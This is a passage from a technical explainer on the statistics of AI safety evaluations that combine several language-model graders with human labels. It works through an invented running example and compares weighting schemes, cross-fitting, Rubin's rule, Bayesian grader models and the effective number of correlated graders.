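where σ² is the variance of the human-only estimate and γ is the smallest eigenvalue of the true matrix. The bound holds when the error is at most half of γ. Two graders that are nearly copies of each other make γ very small, so adding a near-duplicate can make the weights harder to estimate while contributing little information.

Of the three methods, only this one comes with tests on language-model graders. Each of the three experiments used 250 labeled examples:

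- On Chatbot Arena, the task was to estimate how often people preferred Claude 2.1 to an early GPT-4 Turbo. Among the simpler methods, Gemini 2.5 Flash alone was best at low budgets, and Flash together with Gemini 2.5 Pro at high ones. Pro alone was never the best choice, because it correlated no better with the human votes than Flash did and cost more.
- On ProcessBench, a test of finding errors in mathematical solutions, the four graders were Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped after 125, 250, 375 or 500 words of reasoning. Longer reasoning improved the correlation with the correct labels but did not generally reduce the bias. At high budgets, the method used a cascade in which some cheap graders had negative weights.
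- On the factual accuracy of biographies, the graders were small panels of Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite that debated their answers. The reference labels came from a majority vote of a stronger model, not from people.

MultiPPI had the lowest squared error at every budget in all three experiments. But on the biographies, its coverage fell about one point below 95% at the largest budgets. This happens when the evaluator keeps adding grader labels without adding human ones. The shortfall disappeared with 1,000 human-labeled examples. With only 10, coverage was far below 95% for every method tested, including the simple ones.

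None of these experiments scores the safety of responses, but the finding about Gemini Pro suggests a useful check for safety evaluators. Before assuming that the strongest model is the best grader to buy, they can compare how well each grader's scores correlate with human labels at its price, since that is what matters for the interval.

### How many labels does it take to learn the weights?

Adding a grader can only raise the R² the evaluator calculates, even if that grader labels at random, because regression always fits some chance patterns in the data. Part of the apparent gain from a panel is therefore spurious. The invented evaluation is small enough to measure this effect. The first column below shows how much of the variance in the human labels each rule leaves unexplained on the 200 responses. The second shows the leave-one-out figure, calculated as for stacking. Both columns use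 the weights before the final shrinking by 0.9.

| Rule | Weights to fit | Unexplained variance, same labels | Unexplained variance, leaving one out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader A | 1 | 0.0470 | 0.0486 |
| Equal weights | 1 | 0.0458 | 0.0477 |
| Separate weights | 3 | 0.0419 | 0.0465 |

Separate weights are still the best, but their advantage over A alone falls from 11% to 4%, or from about 5% to under 2% in terms of the standard error. The advantage shrinks even with 200 labels and only three graders, because most of the responses give no information about the weights. Everyone called 164 of them safe. A and B disagree on only 12, and B and C on only 8.

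For normally distributed data there is a simple formula for the cost. In the theory of control variates, an older technique for reducing variance that works the same way, fitting K weights multiplies the variance by

(n − 2) / (n − K − 2)

when the number of unlabeled responses is unlimited. That is 1.5% extra for three graders and 200 labels, but 17% for seven graders and 50 labels. By this formula, the three graders would beat A alone with as few as about 21 labels. At an unsafe rate of 11%, however, 21 labels would include only two or three unsafe responses, far too few to show which grader catches them. Safety labels are so unlike normal data that the formula is better read as a minimum cost.

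The number of unsafe responses in the labelled subset is therefore a better guide to how precisely the weights can be estimated than the subset's size. The example has 22 unsafe responses, and its three weights are already rough. If only 1% of a system's responses were unsafe, finding 22 would take about 2,200 labels. With 200 labels there would be about two, and separate weights would be mostly guesswork.

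Zhu and colleagues point out that fitting weights may have to share the human labels with two other tasks, deciding which graders to include and then choosing between several combining rules. They split the labels into separate blocks for these tasks. The error from choosing among M candidate panels and rules is at most of the order of √(log M / n), where n is the number of labels in the block reserved for that choice. Going from 21 candidates to 42, the numbers in their main comparison, raises the bound by 11%, while halving the block raises it by 41%. A long list of candidates therefore adds fairly little error as long as that block is large.

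### Equal weights, one grader or all of them?

Equal weights are optimal when all graders vary equally, overlap equally and correlate equally with people. They are also a good choice when the graders are roughly comparable and there are too few labels to tell them apart. With equal weights, the evaluator has to estimate only λ. In the example, tuned equal weights give a standard error of 1.60 points, compared with 1.54 for separate weights before accounting for the extra error from estimating them.

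A single grader is better when it is clearly stronger than the rest or when, as in the Chatbot Arena experiment, a small budget is better spent on one cheap grader. The case for a single grader is also stronger if earlier studies have identified the best one, because choosing it on the same 200 labels exaggerates how good it is.

In *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, Li (2026) argues against the compromise of keeping only the few most accurate graders. Li combined panels of 38 to 174 graders on four benchmarks where the task is to pick the better of two responses, using half of the examples to set the weights and recalibrate the combined probability, and the other half to test it. Compared with the full panel, keeping only the five most accurate graders raised the log loss, a standard measure of error in probabilities, by 19 to 31% on three benchmarks and by 123% on the fourth, RewardBench 2.

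If the graders' error patterns are known, additional labels cannot make the best prediction worse, because useless ones can be ignored. Even a grader that is right only 30% of the time is as informative as one that is right 70% of the time, because its verdicts can be reversed.

The size of the effect is harder to trust. The full panel's log loss on RewardBench 2 was 0.006, which corresponds to a probability of about 99.4% for the correct answer. That is surprisingly high for a benchmark designed to be difficult. The way the pairs were coded may have revealed the correct answers, which is worth checking. The test also measured predictions for individual pairs, not the width of an interval for an average.

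Li's results are consistent with the advice to fit few weights. The method counts each grader's correct and incorrect verdicts, turns the counts into a weight that is close to zero if the grader's accuracy is uncertain, and then fits a few numbers to recalibrate the total. It doesn't estimate how the 174 graders overlap. An evaluator could similarly fix the graders' relative weights with a simple rule and fit only λ.

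Plain accuracy is a poor basis for that rule in safety evaluations, though. When a system is very safe, accuracy favors graders that call nearly everything safe, and those graders add little to the estimate. Each grader's correlation with the human labels would be a better starting point.

### Fitting and correcting on different labels

The estimate is unbiased if the weights are fixed in advance, but it may be biased if they are fitted to the same labels used for the correction. As with a grading prompt tuned on the labelled subset, errors on the labelled responses would look smaller than errors on new ones, making the interval too narrow. *MEC* (2026), a paper on estimating means from partly labelled data, warns that reusing labels can bias the estimate and distort its variance estimate when the fitted predictor is very flexible. A predictor with only three weights is not very flexible,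 but one that combines thirty graders using 200 labels would be.

One remedy is to use half of the human labels to set the weights and the other half for the correction, but in the example this would lose most of the benefit of using graders. With 100 labels for the correction, the standard error would be about 2.11 points even with the best weights, compared with 2.21 points from using all 200 human labels and no grader.

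Cross-fitting avoids this waste:

1. Divide the 200 labeled responses at random into five groups of 40.
2. Set one group aside and fit the weights on the other 160 responses.
3. Use these weights to compute the graders' weighted sum on the 1,800 other responses and on the 40 set aside.
4. Add the average difference between the human labels and the weighted sum on those 40 to the weighted sum's average on the 1,800.
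5. Repeat for each group and average the five estimates.

Each response's human label corrects only an estimate whose weights were chosen without that response, and all 200 responses contribute to the correction. Each of the five estimates is unbiased, so their average is too. The evaluator calculates the standard error by pooling the 200 differences from step 4, which reflect how well the weights work on responses that weren't used to choose them. If the evaluator also uses human labels to choose the graders or tune λ, those choices should be made within step 2.

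*Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) shows that, when estimating a mean with cross-fitting, the fitted predictor has to meet only a weak requirement, that its average squared error relative to the ideal predictor shrinks to zero. The paper also studies an alternative that takes less computation, which fits the predictor once on all the labels and then enlarges the variance estimate to compensate. For an ordinary regression with three graders and an intercept, the usual adjustment divides the squared errors by 196 instead of 200, which raises the error variance by 2%. Leaving one response out at a time raised it by 11% in the example, so the usual adjustment is probably too small when unsafe responses are rare.

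Weights can also come from labels on an earlier system, which Cowen-Breen and colleagues allow as a source of covariances. Borrowed weights mainly affect the interval's width, unlike a borrowed rectifier, because human labels on the new system still supply the correction. The best weights may differ for a much safer system, so the evaluator should keep the borrowed proportions but refit λ on the new labels, which means estimating one number instead of one for each grader.

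## How does disagreement between graders enter the interval?

All the corrected scores so far rely on human labels for the system under test. Many evaluators have several graders but no such labels, so disagreement between graders is their only sign of how far off the score may be. There are several ways to include this disagreement in the interval. Each assumes something different about how the graders relate to the human rate, so the standard errors in the running example range from 0.6 to 4.1 points.

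### Averaging alone leaves the choice of grader out

Suppose the evaluator knows from earlier work that graders A, B and C should have weights of 0.65, 0.26 and 0.09, but has no human labels for this system. The weighted average of their raw scores on the 1,800 responses is 10.0%. Each response now has a weighted label between 0 and 1, and the usual standard error is the standard deviation of these labels divided by √1,800. With the covariances from the labelled subset, this is

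√(w′Sw/N) = √(0.072/1,800) = 0.63 points

and the interval runs from 8.8 to 11.3%. It is slightly narrower than the interval from grader A alone, even though the three graders' scores range from 8.5 to 15.5%. The formula measures how much this panel's average would change with another sample of responses. It contains nothing about how much the score would change with other graders, and with enough responses the interval would shrink to a point at about 10.0%.

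### Adding the spread between the graders

To include the choice of grader, suppose that one of the three has the right unsafe rate and that grader j's weight is the probability that it is the one. The true rate is then uncertain for two reasons: nobody knows which grader is right, and each grader's score has its own sampling error. The variance of such a mixture is the average variance within graders plus the variance between them:

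Var = Σⱼ wⱼ [ sⱼ² + (θⱼ − θ̄)² ]

where θⱼ is grader j's score, sⱼ its standard error and θ̄ the weighted average. In squared percentage points, the example gives:

| Grader | Weight | sⱼ² | (θⱼ − θ̄)² | Contribution to the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.65 | 0.43 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| B | 0.26 | 0.59 | 3.9 | 1.2 |
| C | 0.09 | 0.73 | 30.0 | 2.7 |

The standard error is 2.4 percentage points and the interval is 5.4% to 14.7%. Grader C has only 9% of the weight but contributes almost half of the variance, because its score is far from the average. Disagreement between graders accounts for about 91% of the variance, so even an unlimited number of responses would only reduce the standard error to 2.3 points.

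This interval is wider than the one from the 200 human labels alone, which runs from 6.7% to 15.3%. The 5,400 grader labels therefore provide less information than the 200 human labels, and they provide it only under a strong assumption.

The idea comes from Buckland, Burnham and Augustin, who proposed it in 1997 for averages of statistical models. Kabaila, Welsh and Wijethunga (2019), in *Finite sample properties of the Buckland-Burnham-Augustin confidence interval*, give the original formula, which averages square roots instead of variances:

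SE = Σⱼ wⱼ √( sⱼ² + (θⱼ − θ̄)² )

This standard error can never exceed the square root of the mixture variance. In the example, it is 2.1 points, which gives an interval of 5.9 to 14.2%. The mixture variance is standard in Bayesian model averaging, where the weights really are probabilities that each model is true.

A grader's weight is usually not the probability that its score is right. Xu and colleagues say explicitly that a PUMA weight is not the probability that a candidate is the best one, and the same is true of stacking weights. A's weight of 0.65 doesn't mean that its score has a 65% chance of being right. The interval of 5.4 to 14.7% is a reasonable warning about disagreement, but it isn't guaranteed to cover the human rate 95% of the time. If the graders shared a bias and agreed closely, the formula would give a narrow interval around the wrong value.

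### Rubin's rule

Another formula comes from surveys with missing answers. In multiple imputation, which Donald Rubin set out in a 1987 book, a statistician fills in the missing answers several times with random draws from a model of what they might have been. Each completed dataset gives an estimate θⱼ and a variance sⱼ². For m datasets, the total variance is

T = W̄ + (1 + 1/m) B, with B = Σ(θⱼ − θ̄)²/(m − 1)

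where W̄ is the average of the sⱼ². For graders, the missing answers are the human labels, and each grader fills them in once. With equal weights the average score in the example is 12.0%, W̄ is 0.58 and B is 12.25, so T is 16.9 and the standard error is 4.1 points. An interval of plus or minus 1.96 standard errors would be 3.9 to 20.1%.

The mixture formula with equal weights would give 3.0 points. Rubin's rule gives more because it divides by m − 1 instead of m and adds B/m. The term (1 + 1/m)B is the variance of the difference between one new draw and the average of m earlier ones. Applied to graders, the rule therefore treats the human rate as the score of one more grader from the same population as A, B and C. In multiple imputation, a similar assumption holds by design if the imputation model is right, but A, B and C are commercial language models that were not designed to produce scores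 scattered around the human rate.

Outside AI safety, Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2026) used Rubin's formula in *Nine Raters, One Index* to pool results from nine language-model graders. Each model estimated how much generative AI could speed up 44 work tasks in each of 25 groups of British occupations. The share of British jobs scoring above 0.5 on the resulting index ranged from under 0.1% to 38%, depending on the grader. The graders agreed much more on how the jobs ranked, so the researchers used ranks. They ran each analysis once per grader before pooling the results.

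The share of the pooled variance that came from disagreement between graders varied greatly. With all nine graders, pay in more exposed occupations fell relative to pay in others after 2022, and disagreement made up about 5% of the variance. In an analysis of online job adverts that also allowed for remote work, it made up 98%. Seven graders gave significant positive results there, so an analysis using any one of them alone would have reported a clear finding. The other two gave small negative results, and the pooled estimate was indistinguishable from zero. In the safety example the share is 97%, similar to that in the job advert analysis.

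Henseke and colleagues describe their use of the rule as heuristic. Their nine graders are not imputations, draws from a posterior distribution or a random sample of language models, so the pooled interval has no formal coverage over possible graders. The paper also reports the range of the nine results next to every pooled figure. An evaluator with three graders can easily do the same, and readers may learn more from "8.5 to 15.5%, depending on the grader" than from a standard error of 4.1 points.

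### A fixed panel or a population of graders?

Much of the difference between these standard errors comes from the choice of target. With equal weights, the same three scores give:

| Quantity the interval should contain | Variance | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of these three graders | Sampling of responses only | 0.7 points |
| Average score over a population of graders | Sampling + B/3 | 2.1 points |
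| Score that one new grader would give | Sampling + B + B/3 | 4.1 points |

If a benchmark's rules name the three graders, its interval doesn't need to include B, the variance between graders. For a claim about language-model graders in general, such as "language-model graders put the rate at 12%", B/3 must be added to the variance. A forecast of the score from next year's grader needs both B/3 and the full B.

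Three graders are far too few to estimate B well. Their scores have a standard deviation of 3.5 points, but if graders' scores are normally distributed, the 95% interval for the population's standard deviation runs from 1.8 to 22 points. With ten graders and the same observed spread, it would run from 2.4 to 6.4 points. The multiplier of 1.96 does not account for this uncertainty. The *t*-distribution for three graders gives a multiplier of about 4.3, which widens the interval for the population average from 7.8–16.2% to 2.8–21.2%. Rubin's full procedure also uses a *t*-distribution, and its interval would run from below zero to nearly 29%.

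These calculations also assume that the graders are a random sample, but evaluators rarely choose them at random. Henseke and colleagues measured how consistently two graders ranked the same tasks, on a scale where 1 means perfect consistency. They found 0.756 for models from different companies and 0.745 for different versions of Google's models. A panel with only the latest model from each company could therefore underestimate how much a future version would change the score.

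### Messing's formula and its coverage

Messing extends the population approach to the wording of the grading prompt and to repeated runs. Leaving out two terms for temperature, the variance of the average score is

Var = σ²ᵣ/N + σ²ₚ/V + σ²_g/M + σ²ᵣₚ/(NV) + σ²ᵣ_g/(NM) + σ²ₚ_g/(VM) + σ²ₑ/(NVM) + σ²ₙ/(NVMR)

for N responses, V wordings, M graders and R repeats. The subscripts r, p and g stand for responses, prompt wordings and graders, and pairs of letters for their interactions. The last two terms are leftover variation and noise between runs. Each source of variance is divided by the number of separate draws the evaluator has made from it.

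Adding responses shrinks every term that contains N. The terms for graders, wordings and their interaction don't contain N, so they set a minimum interval width that only more graders or wordings can reduce. The grader term was the largest in the AILuminate test described earlier.

Messing divides the squared differences between graders by M instead of the usual M − 1, which makes the estimate of σ²_g too small, by a third for a panel of three. In the running example, with one wording and one run, this lowers the standard error from 2.1 points to 1.8. He also describes graders as a fixed factor because evaluators choose them on purpose, but the interval allows for new graders. For a fixed panel, he recommends holding the graders and wordings constant and resampling only the items, which gives the standard error of 0.7 points in the table above.

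In Messing's Chatbot Arena test, coverage of the ordinary intervals, which used one grader and one wording, fell to 78% at 2,000 comparisons, while coverage of the corrected intervals stayed at or above 95%. As the number of comparisons grew, the ordinary intervals kept narrowing around the average for that one grader and wording, but the corrected intervals approached their minimum width.

The true value in this test was 38.9%, the average over the panel's own three graders and five wordings. The reported coverage is therefore coverage of the panel's own average, not of a human rate. If all 15 combinations of grader and wording had been ten points too high, the coverage would have been the same. Averaging raised agreement with human voters on individual comparisons, from 67.0% to 72.5% with ratings and from 68.3% to 69.6% with direct choices, but the panel could still be biased on average.

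Messing checked intervals against correct answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models. Coverage was at least 97% at every budget, compared with 91% and 93% for ordinary intervals at the two smallest budgets. MMLU is scored with an answer key, so the test involved no graders and supports only the parts of the formula that account for questions and wordings.

Including such terms can change which models a leaderboard separates. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of AI agents, the published intervals reflected only repeated runs of the same tasks, and they separated 4 of 16 neighbouring pairs of models. Once Messing allowed for the choice of tasks and of the software that runs the agent, the intervals of all 16 pairs overlapped.

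### Bayesian models of graders

Bayesian methods can treat the between-grader variance as one more unknown quantity with its own distribution. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, propose regression models in which a label depends on both the response and the grader. For safe and unsafe labels, one such model would be

log-odds(unsafe) = β₀ + β₁ × type + uⱼ + vᵢ

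where type is +1 for an automated grader and −1 for a person, uⱼ is the strictness of grader j and vᵢ describes response i. The average gap between automated graders and people is 2β₁ on the log-odds scale. To get an interval for the human rate, the evaluator sets type to −1 and computes the unsafe rate for each of many random draws from the fitted distribution of the unknowns. The interval can't extend below zero, unlike several of those above.

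Dubois and colleagues illustrate the approach with a hypothetical researcher who scores 100 answers from 1 to 10 and then has an automated grader score them too. The fitted model correctly estimates that the automated grader gives lower scores. Further versions test whether a grader is biased towards one system or towards long answers, and whether disagreement is concentrated on certain items. All the data are simulated, so the examples show how to fit and interpret the models but don't measure how often their intervals contain the true value.

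Estimating β₁ requires human labels. Without them, the result depends on the evaluator's prior, the distribution assumed for β₁ before seeing any data. With three graders, the estimated spread of uⱼ also depends heavily on the prior. The evaluator can easily check this by trying several priors and reporting how the interval changes. If human labels are available, the evaluator could instead use PPI, which makes no assumption about the pattern of the graders' errors. The regression above assumes that each grader is equally strict on every response, measured in log-odds, so its interval may be wrong if a grader is strict about medical advice but lenient about weapons.

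*Judging LLMs on a Simplex* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2025) examines what can be learned from graders without human labels. A grader's expected score, sθ + f(1 − θ), depends on its error rates as well as on the true rate θ. Grader B's score of 12% fits a true rate of 12% if B is perfect, zero if B wrongly flags 12% of safe responses, and 100% if B catches only 12% of unsafe ones. The paper shows that adding graders does not generally solve this, because each has its own unknown s and f. Assuming that graders err independently would add information, but B and C make the same mistake on 12 of the 200 labeled responses.

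When there are only two possible labels, milder conditions are enough to rank systems. If a grader has the same error rates on every system and is more likely to flag an unsafe response than a safe one, a higher score means a higher unsafe rate. The ranking can fail when the error rates differ, as with Chouldechova and colleagues' two systems, which had the same unsafe rate but scored 46% and 60%.

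Vossler and colleagues therefore use a prior that includes doubt about whether error rates are equal. They tested the method on 19 language models, with two small and now old graders. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, nominal 95% intervals for a model's rank contained the true rank 85% of the time, compared with 72% for intervals from resampling. On the mathematics test Omni-MATH, coverage was only 56% when the method assumed equal error rates. It rose to 72% with some doubt about that assumption and to 90% with much more. Including such doubt can thus improve coverage by widening the intervals, but these intervals are for ranks. An estimate of an unsafe rate without human labels would depend mostly on the prior.

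### Disagreement after human labels have corrected the scores

An evaluator who has corrected each grader's score with human labels should not add the between-grader variance separately. The corrected scores for graders A, B and C are 11.5%, 11.0% and 10.5%, and all estimate the same human rate. They differ only because of which responses were labelled, and the standard error of the corrected average already includes that variation.

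Putting the corrected scores into the mixture formula gives a standard error of 1.87 points, compared with the correct 1.60 for the stacked average. Most of the excess arises because the formula averages the graders' separate variances, which does not account for the errors that cancel when the scores are averaged. Little of it comes from the spread between the scores.

Disagreement on individual responses actually helps at this stage. For weights that sum to one, the squared error of the averaged label on any response equals

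Σⱼ wⱼ(Y − gⱼ)² − Σⱼ wⱼ(gⱼ − ḡ)²

where ḡ is the weighted average of the graders' labels. The average error of the individual graders comes first, and their disagreement is subtracted from it. In the labelled subset these terms are 0.059 and 0.016, which gives the panel's prediction risk of 0.043. For graders of a given accuracy, more disagreement means that fewer of their mistakes coincide, and so a more precise corrected score.

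The difference between A's and C's corrected scores is a useful check. It depends only on how often each grader flags responses inside and outside the labeled subset, because the human labels cancel. Here the difference is 1.0 point with a standard error of 2.0, which is consistent with chance. A difference of five or six points would suggest that the labeled responses were not a random draw, or that a grader had changed between the two sets. In that case, the evaluator should find the cause instead of widening the interval to cover it.

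### Why estimated weights upset ordinary intervals

So far the weights have been fixed. When the evaluator estimates them from the same data as the score, the usual formula can fail for another reason. For example, an economist might average a regression that includes a doubtful variable with one that omits it. If chance makes the variable's effect look small, the model that omits it gets more weight. The same noise then affects both the weights and the estimates, so their product need not be normally distributed.

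Hjort and Claeskens worked out the large-sample distribution of such averages in 2003. Their *Rejoinder to the discussants* (Hjort and Claeskens, 2003) describes the limits for one class of these estimators as non-linear mixtures of biased normal distributions. Their theory assumes that the doubtful effects have size δ/√n, so they shrink as the sample grows but stay about as large as the noise. Some of the discussants found this unrealistic. Hjort and Claeskens reply that the assumption gives good approximations for the sample at hand, and that they don't believe a parameter changes when the sample goes from 100 to 101. The assumption keeps bias and variance comparable in size, which is when choosing between models is difficult.

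Xu and colleagues prove a similar result for PUMA, with the number of candidates fixed and the same assumption about small effects. Their Theorem 4 states that

√n(θ̂ − θ) → Σₘ vₘΛₘ

The Λₘ are the limiting errors of the candidates, and the vₘ are the limits of the estimated weights. The vₘ remain random however large the sample, and they depend on the same normal variables as the Λₘ. The sum is therefore a nonlinear function of normal variables, so an interval of plus or minus 1.96 standard errors need not give 95% coverage.

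Kabaila and colleagues calculated the coverage of the Buckland interval when two regressions, one with an extra variable, are averaged using weights from the Akaike information criterion. In large samples, the coverage of a nominal 95% interval could fall to 83% when the quantity of interest was strongly correlated with the extra variable's coefficient. The interval was also longer on average than an ordinary interval with the same minimum coverage. They concluded that the Buckland interval cannot be generally recommended.

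*On the asymptotic distribution of model averaging based on information criterion* (2019) gives a more favourable result, confirming that Buckland-type intervals are valid when the parameters stay fixed as the sample grows. The two findings are compatible because enough data eventually show which variables matter if the parameters are fixed, but never do if the effects are about as large as the noise. An analyst with one dataset can't easily tell which description is closer.

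*Prediction Intervals for Model Averaging* (Qu, Wang and Zhang, 2025) shows that, for linear regressions, Mallows weights converge at the usual rate when there is a single best mixture, but may stay random when several mixtures are equally good. Near-duplicate graders would create the same problem. It matters less for graders than for regressions if human labels correct the graders' scores, because the corrected scores all estimate the same quantity, so an error in the weights has little effect on their average.

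In the running example, the four changed labels that would lower A's stacking weight to 0.48 would raise B's to 0.39 and C's to 0.13. Applying these new weights to the raw scores moves the average from 10.0% to 10.8%, a larger change than the 0.63-point standard error from simple averaging. Applying them to the corrected scores moves the average only from 11.3% to 11.2%, because the corrected scores are within a point of each other, while the raw scores are up to seven points apart. The corrected scores also get closer together as the number of human labels grows. With four times as many labels, the standard error from human labelling would halve, but the effect of errors in the weights would fall to about a quarter.

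Sample splitting and cross-fitting, described in the previous section, deal with most of what remains, because the weights are then fixed numbers for the purposes of the correction. In cross-fitting, though, the groups still share most of the data used to fit the weights.

Lyu and Thompson allow for that overlap in their audit of workplace evaluations by adding a term for how much the fitted corrections vary between groups. They call this term a heuristic and checked the intervals' coverage only by simulation. For tuned PPI with raw grader scores, which needs no fitted recalibration curve, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value 92 to 96% of the time. Those simulations used one grader at a time, so they don't test estimated weights for a panel.

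Splitting the data does not help a panel without human labels on the system under test. It makes the weights independent of the scores, but the weighted average still estimates the graders' scores rather than human labels. Qu and colleagues' intervals apply to model averages with estimated weights, and in simulations with 150 observations their coverage was close to the nominal level even when half of the data was used for fitting. However, each interval predicts the outcome of one new case, such as the price of a particular house. For a safety benchmark, that outcome would be the human label of one more response, so the interval could only be "safe", "unsafe" or "either".

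## When does averaging fail because graders share the same mistakes?

An interval based on disagreement between graders relies on their errors scattering around the human rate. But language models learn from similar text, and safety graders often learn from similar human labels, so a whole panel may misjudge the same responses. The graders then agree with each other, and adding more of them narrows the interval without moving it towards the right value.

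### Why disagreement cannot reveal a common bias

Write θ for the human rate and θⱼ for the score that grader j would give with an unlimited number of responses. Each grader's bias has a part b that all the graders have in common and a part dⱼ of its own:

θⱼ = θ + b + dⱼ

Here b is the average bias of the graders, so the dⱼ average to zero. If the weights sum to one, the panel's score is

Σⱼ wⱼθⱼ = θ + b + Σⱼ wⱼdⱼ

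Good weights can make the last term small, because some of the dⱼ are positive and others negative, but they don't change b. The difference between two graders' scores is dⱼ − dₖ, which doesn't contain b, so the between-grader variance measures only the spread of the dⱼ.

In the invented evaluation, graders A, B and C score the 1,800 responses at 8.5, 12.0 and 15.5%, and the human rate is about 11%. Suppose that another 6% of the responses were unsafe in a way that all three graders overlook. The human rate would be 17%, but every grader's label would be the same as before:

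| | Human rate 11% | Human rate 17% |
|---|---|---|
| Bias of A, B and C, in points | −2.5, +1.0, +4.5 | −8.5, −5.0, −1.5 |
| Common part b | +1.0 | −5.0 |
| Own parts of A, B and C | −3.5, 0, +3.5 | −3.5, 0, +3.5 |
| Interval that includes the between-grader variance | 7.8 to 16.2% | 7.8 to 16.2% |

The interval contains 11% but misses 17%. Thirty graders with the same average and spread would narrow the interval to about 10 to 14%, which misses 17% by more. In general, a nominal 95% interval covers the human rate 83% of the time when b equals one standard error, 48% of the time at two standard errors, and 15% at three. In the right-hand column, b is 2.3 standard errors with three graders and more than five with thirty.

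*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that no formula can correct for shared mistakes using the graders' scores alone. In the proof, each score is the response's true quality plus the grader's error. If some responses were better and every grader's error on them were lower by the same amount, the scores would not change, so they cannot show which situation is real. Telling the two apart requires outside evidence, such as human labels, or an assumption about how graders err.

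Low disagreement can even accompany a less accurate average. Suppose each grader's error is the sum of a shared component c and a component uⱼ of its own, all independent. For k graders,

variance of the average's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/k

expected disagreement = Var(u) × (k − 1)/k

Take two panels of five graders, all equally inaccurate individually:

| | Var(c) | Var(u) | Disagreement | Variance of the average's error |
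|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel with separate errors | 0 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Panel with mostly shared errors | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.92 |

The graders in the second panel disagree a tenth as much as those in the first, but the error variance of their average is 4.6 times as large. An evaluator who took agreement as a sign of accuracy would choose the second panel and get a less accurate average.

### Responses that fool the whole panel

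Comparing grades with human labels reveals shared errors. All three graders get six of the labeled responses wrong, passing four that are unsafe and flagging two that are safe. However the graders are weighted, these six responses keep the prediction risk at or above 0.03, about 70% of the 0.043 that stacking reached.

Voting has a similar limit. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, shows that if a combined answer always matches at least one member's answer, its accuracy cannot exceed 1 − β, where β is the share of cases that every member gets wrong. In the example, every grader is wrong in 6 of 200 cases, so β is 3% and no vote can be right more than 97% of the time. A majority vote of A, B and C is right 94% of the time, slightly less often than A alone at 95%. Because the estimate of β rests on only six cases, its exact 95% interval is wide, from 1.1% to 6.4%.

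Evaluators often measure overlap by how strongly each pair of graders' errors correlate, but Chen proves that pairwise correlations don't determine β. Suppose three graders each make 12 mistakes on 200 responses, and each pair shares four of them. All three graders are wrong on four responses if every pair shares the same four, but on none if each pair shares a different four. The correlations and the prediction risk of an equally weighted average are the same in both cases, but the best possible vote is right 98% of the time in the first case and 100% in the second.

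Real models seem to fail together more often than their pairwise correlations imply. Chen had 67 models answer 330 mathematics problems, and all 67 failed on 17 of them, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to every pairwise correlation predicted that they would all fail on 2.3%. The size of this gap may not carry over to graders, because 17 problems is a small number and the models were answering questions rather than grading. But an evaluator with human labels can count the responses that every grader gets wrong.

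### The effective number of graders

Pairwise correlations do determine how much an average gains from extra graders. Suppose k graders have errors with the same variance σ² and an average pairwise correlation of φ. The variance of their average error is

(1/k²) × [ kσ² + k(k − 1)φσ² ] = σ² × [ 1 + (k − 1)φ ] / k

With m independent graders it would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of graders, the number of independent graders that would carry as much information as the correlated panel:

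m = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The survey statistician Leslie Kish published the same correction in 1965 for samples whose members resemble each other. As k grows, m approaches 1/φ, so correlation puts a ceiling on what any number of graders can contribute:

| Average correlation φ | 3 graders | 9 graders | 30 graders | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 9 | 30 | no limit |
| 0.10 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 7.7 | 10 |
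| 0.39 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| 0.54 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.9 |

The last row shows the invented evaluation. Errors correlate at 0.48 between graders A and B, 0.41 between A and C, and 0.74 between B and C. The average correlation is 0.54, so the three graders are equivalent to about 1.4 independent graders.

The effective number of graders does not measure bias in the score. If three graders each wrongly flag 5% of responses, but never the same ones, their errors are almost uncorrelated and their average is still five points too high. If graders instead make exactly the same mistakes, with as many misses as false alarms, they are worth only one grader, but their score is correct. Without human labels, whether the interval covers the human rate depends on the common bias b. After human labels have been used to remove that bias, the width of the interval depends on how much the graders'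 errors overlap.

### Nine graders and thirty-two graders

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Guneet Kohli measured φ for nine language models from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The main task was language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither. 100 people labeled each of the 1,000 items, and the majority label counted as correct. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine graders were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones (95% interval 2.07 to 2.31). Adding more graders with the same average correlation could raise that number to at most about 2.6.

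If the graders had kept their individual error rates but voted independently, their majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time. It was right only 72.0% of the time, while the best single grader was right 71.8% of the time. Even when all nine graders agreed, as they did on 319 items, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if they had voted independently.

The difficulty of the items seems to explain only a small part of the shortfall. Kohli grouped items by how much people disagreed about them and simulated independent votes within each group. Difficulty explained only 7% of the shortfall with three groups and 14% with ten. But human disagreement is an imperfect measure of what language models find hard, so difficulty could explain more than Kohli measured.

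Choosing graders from different companies did little to reduce the correlation between them. Pairs from the same company had correlations only 0.05 higher than other pairs, and the three most correlated pairs all combined graders from different companies. A panel with the best grader from each of the seven companies was equivalent to 1.93 independent graders. Asking the graders to reason step by step raised the correlation and lowered the effective number of independent graders to 1.94.

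Better weighting also helped little. Weights based on accuracy raised the panel from 72.0% to 72.2%. Across four datasets, the stable methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and a vote among graders with independent errors. Weights that used the error correlations, as stacking does, closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a plain vote on another dataset.

All of this evidence comes from language inference and preference tasks, not safety tasks. Kohli deliberately included many items that people disagree about. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the effective number was somewhat higher, at 2.67.

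Using more and newer graders barely changes the result. Li, Yu and Li used 32 models, including GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 5, on the same three language-inference tasks and found them equivalent to 1.97, 2.23 and 2.00 independent graders. In their toxicity test, which is closer to safety, at least 50 people had labeled each comment, and the 32 models were equivalent to 1.68 independent graders. Averaging left 57% of the variance of a typical grader's errors, compared with the 3% that 32 independent graders would have left.

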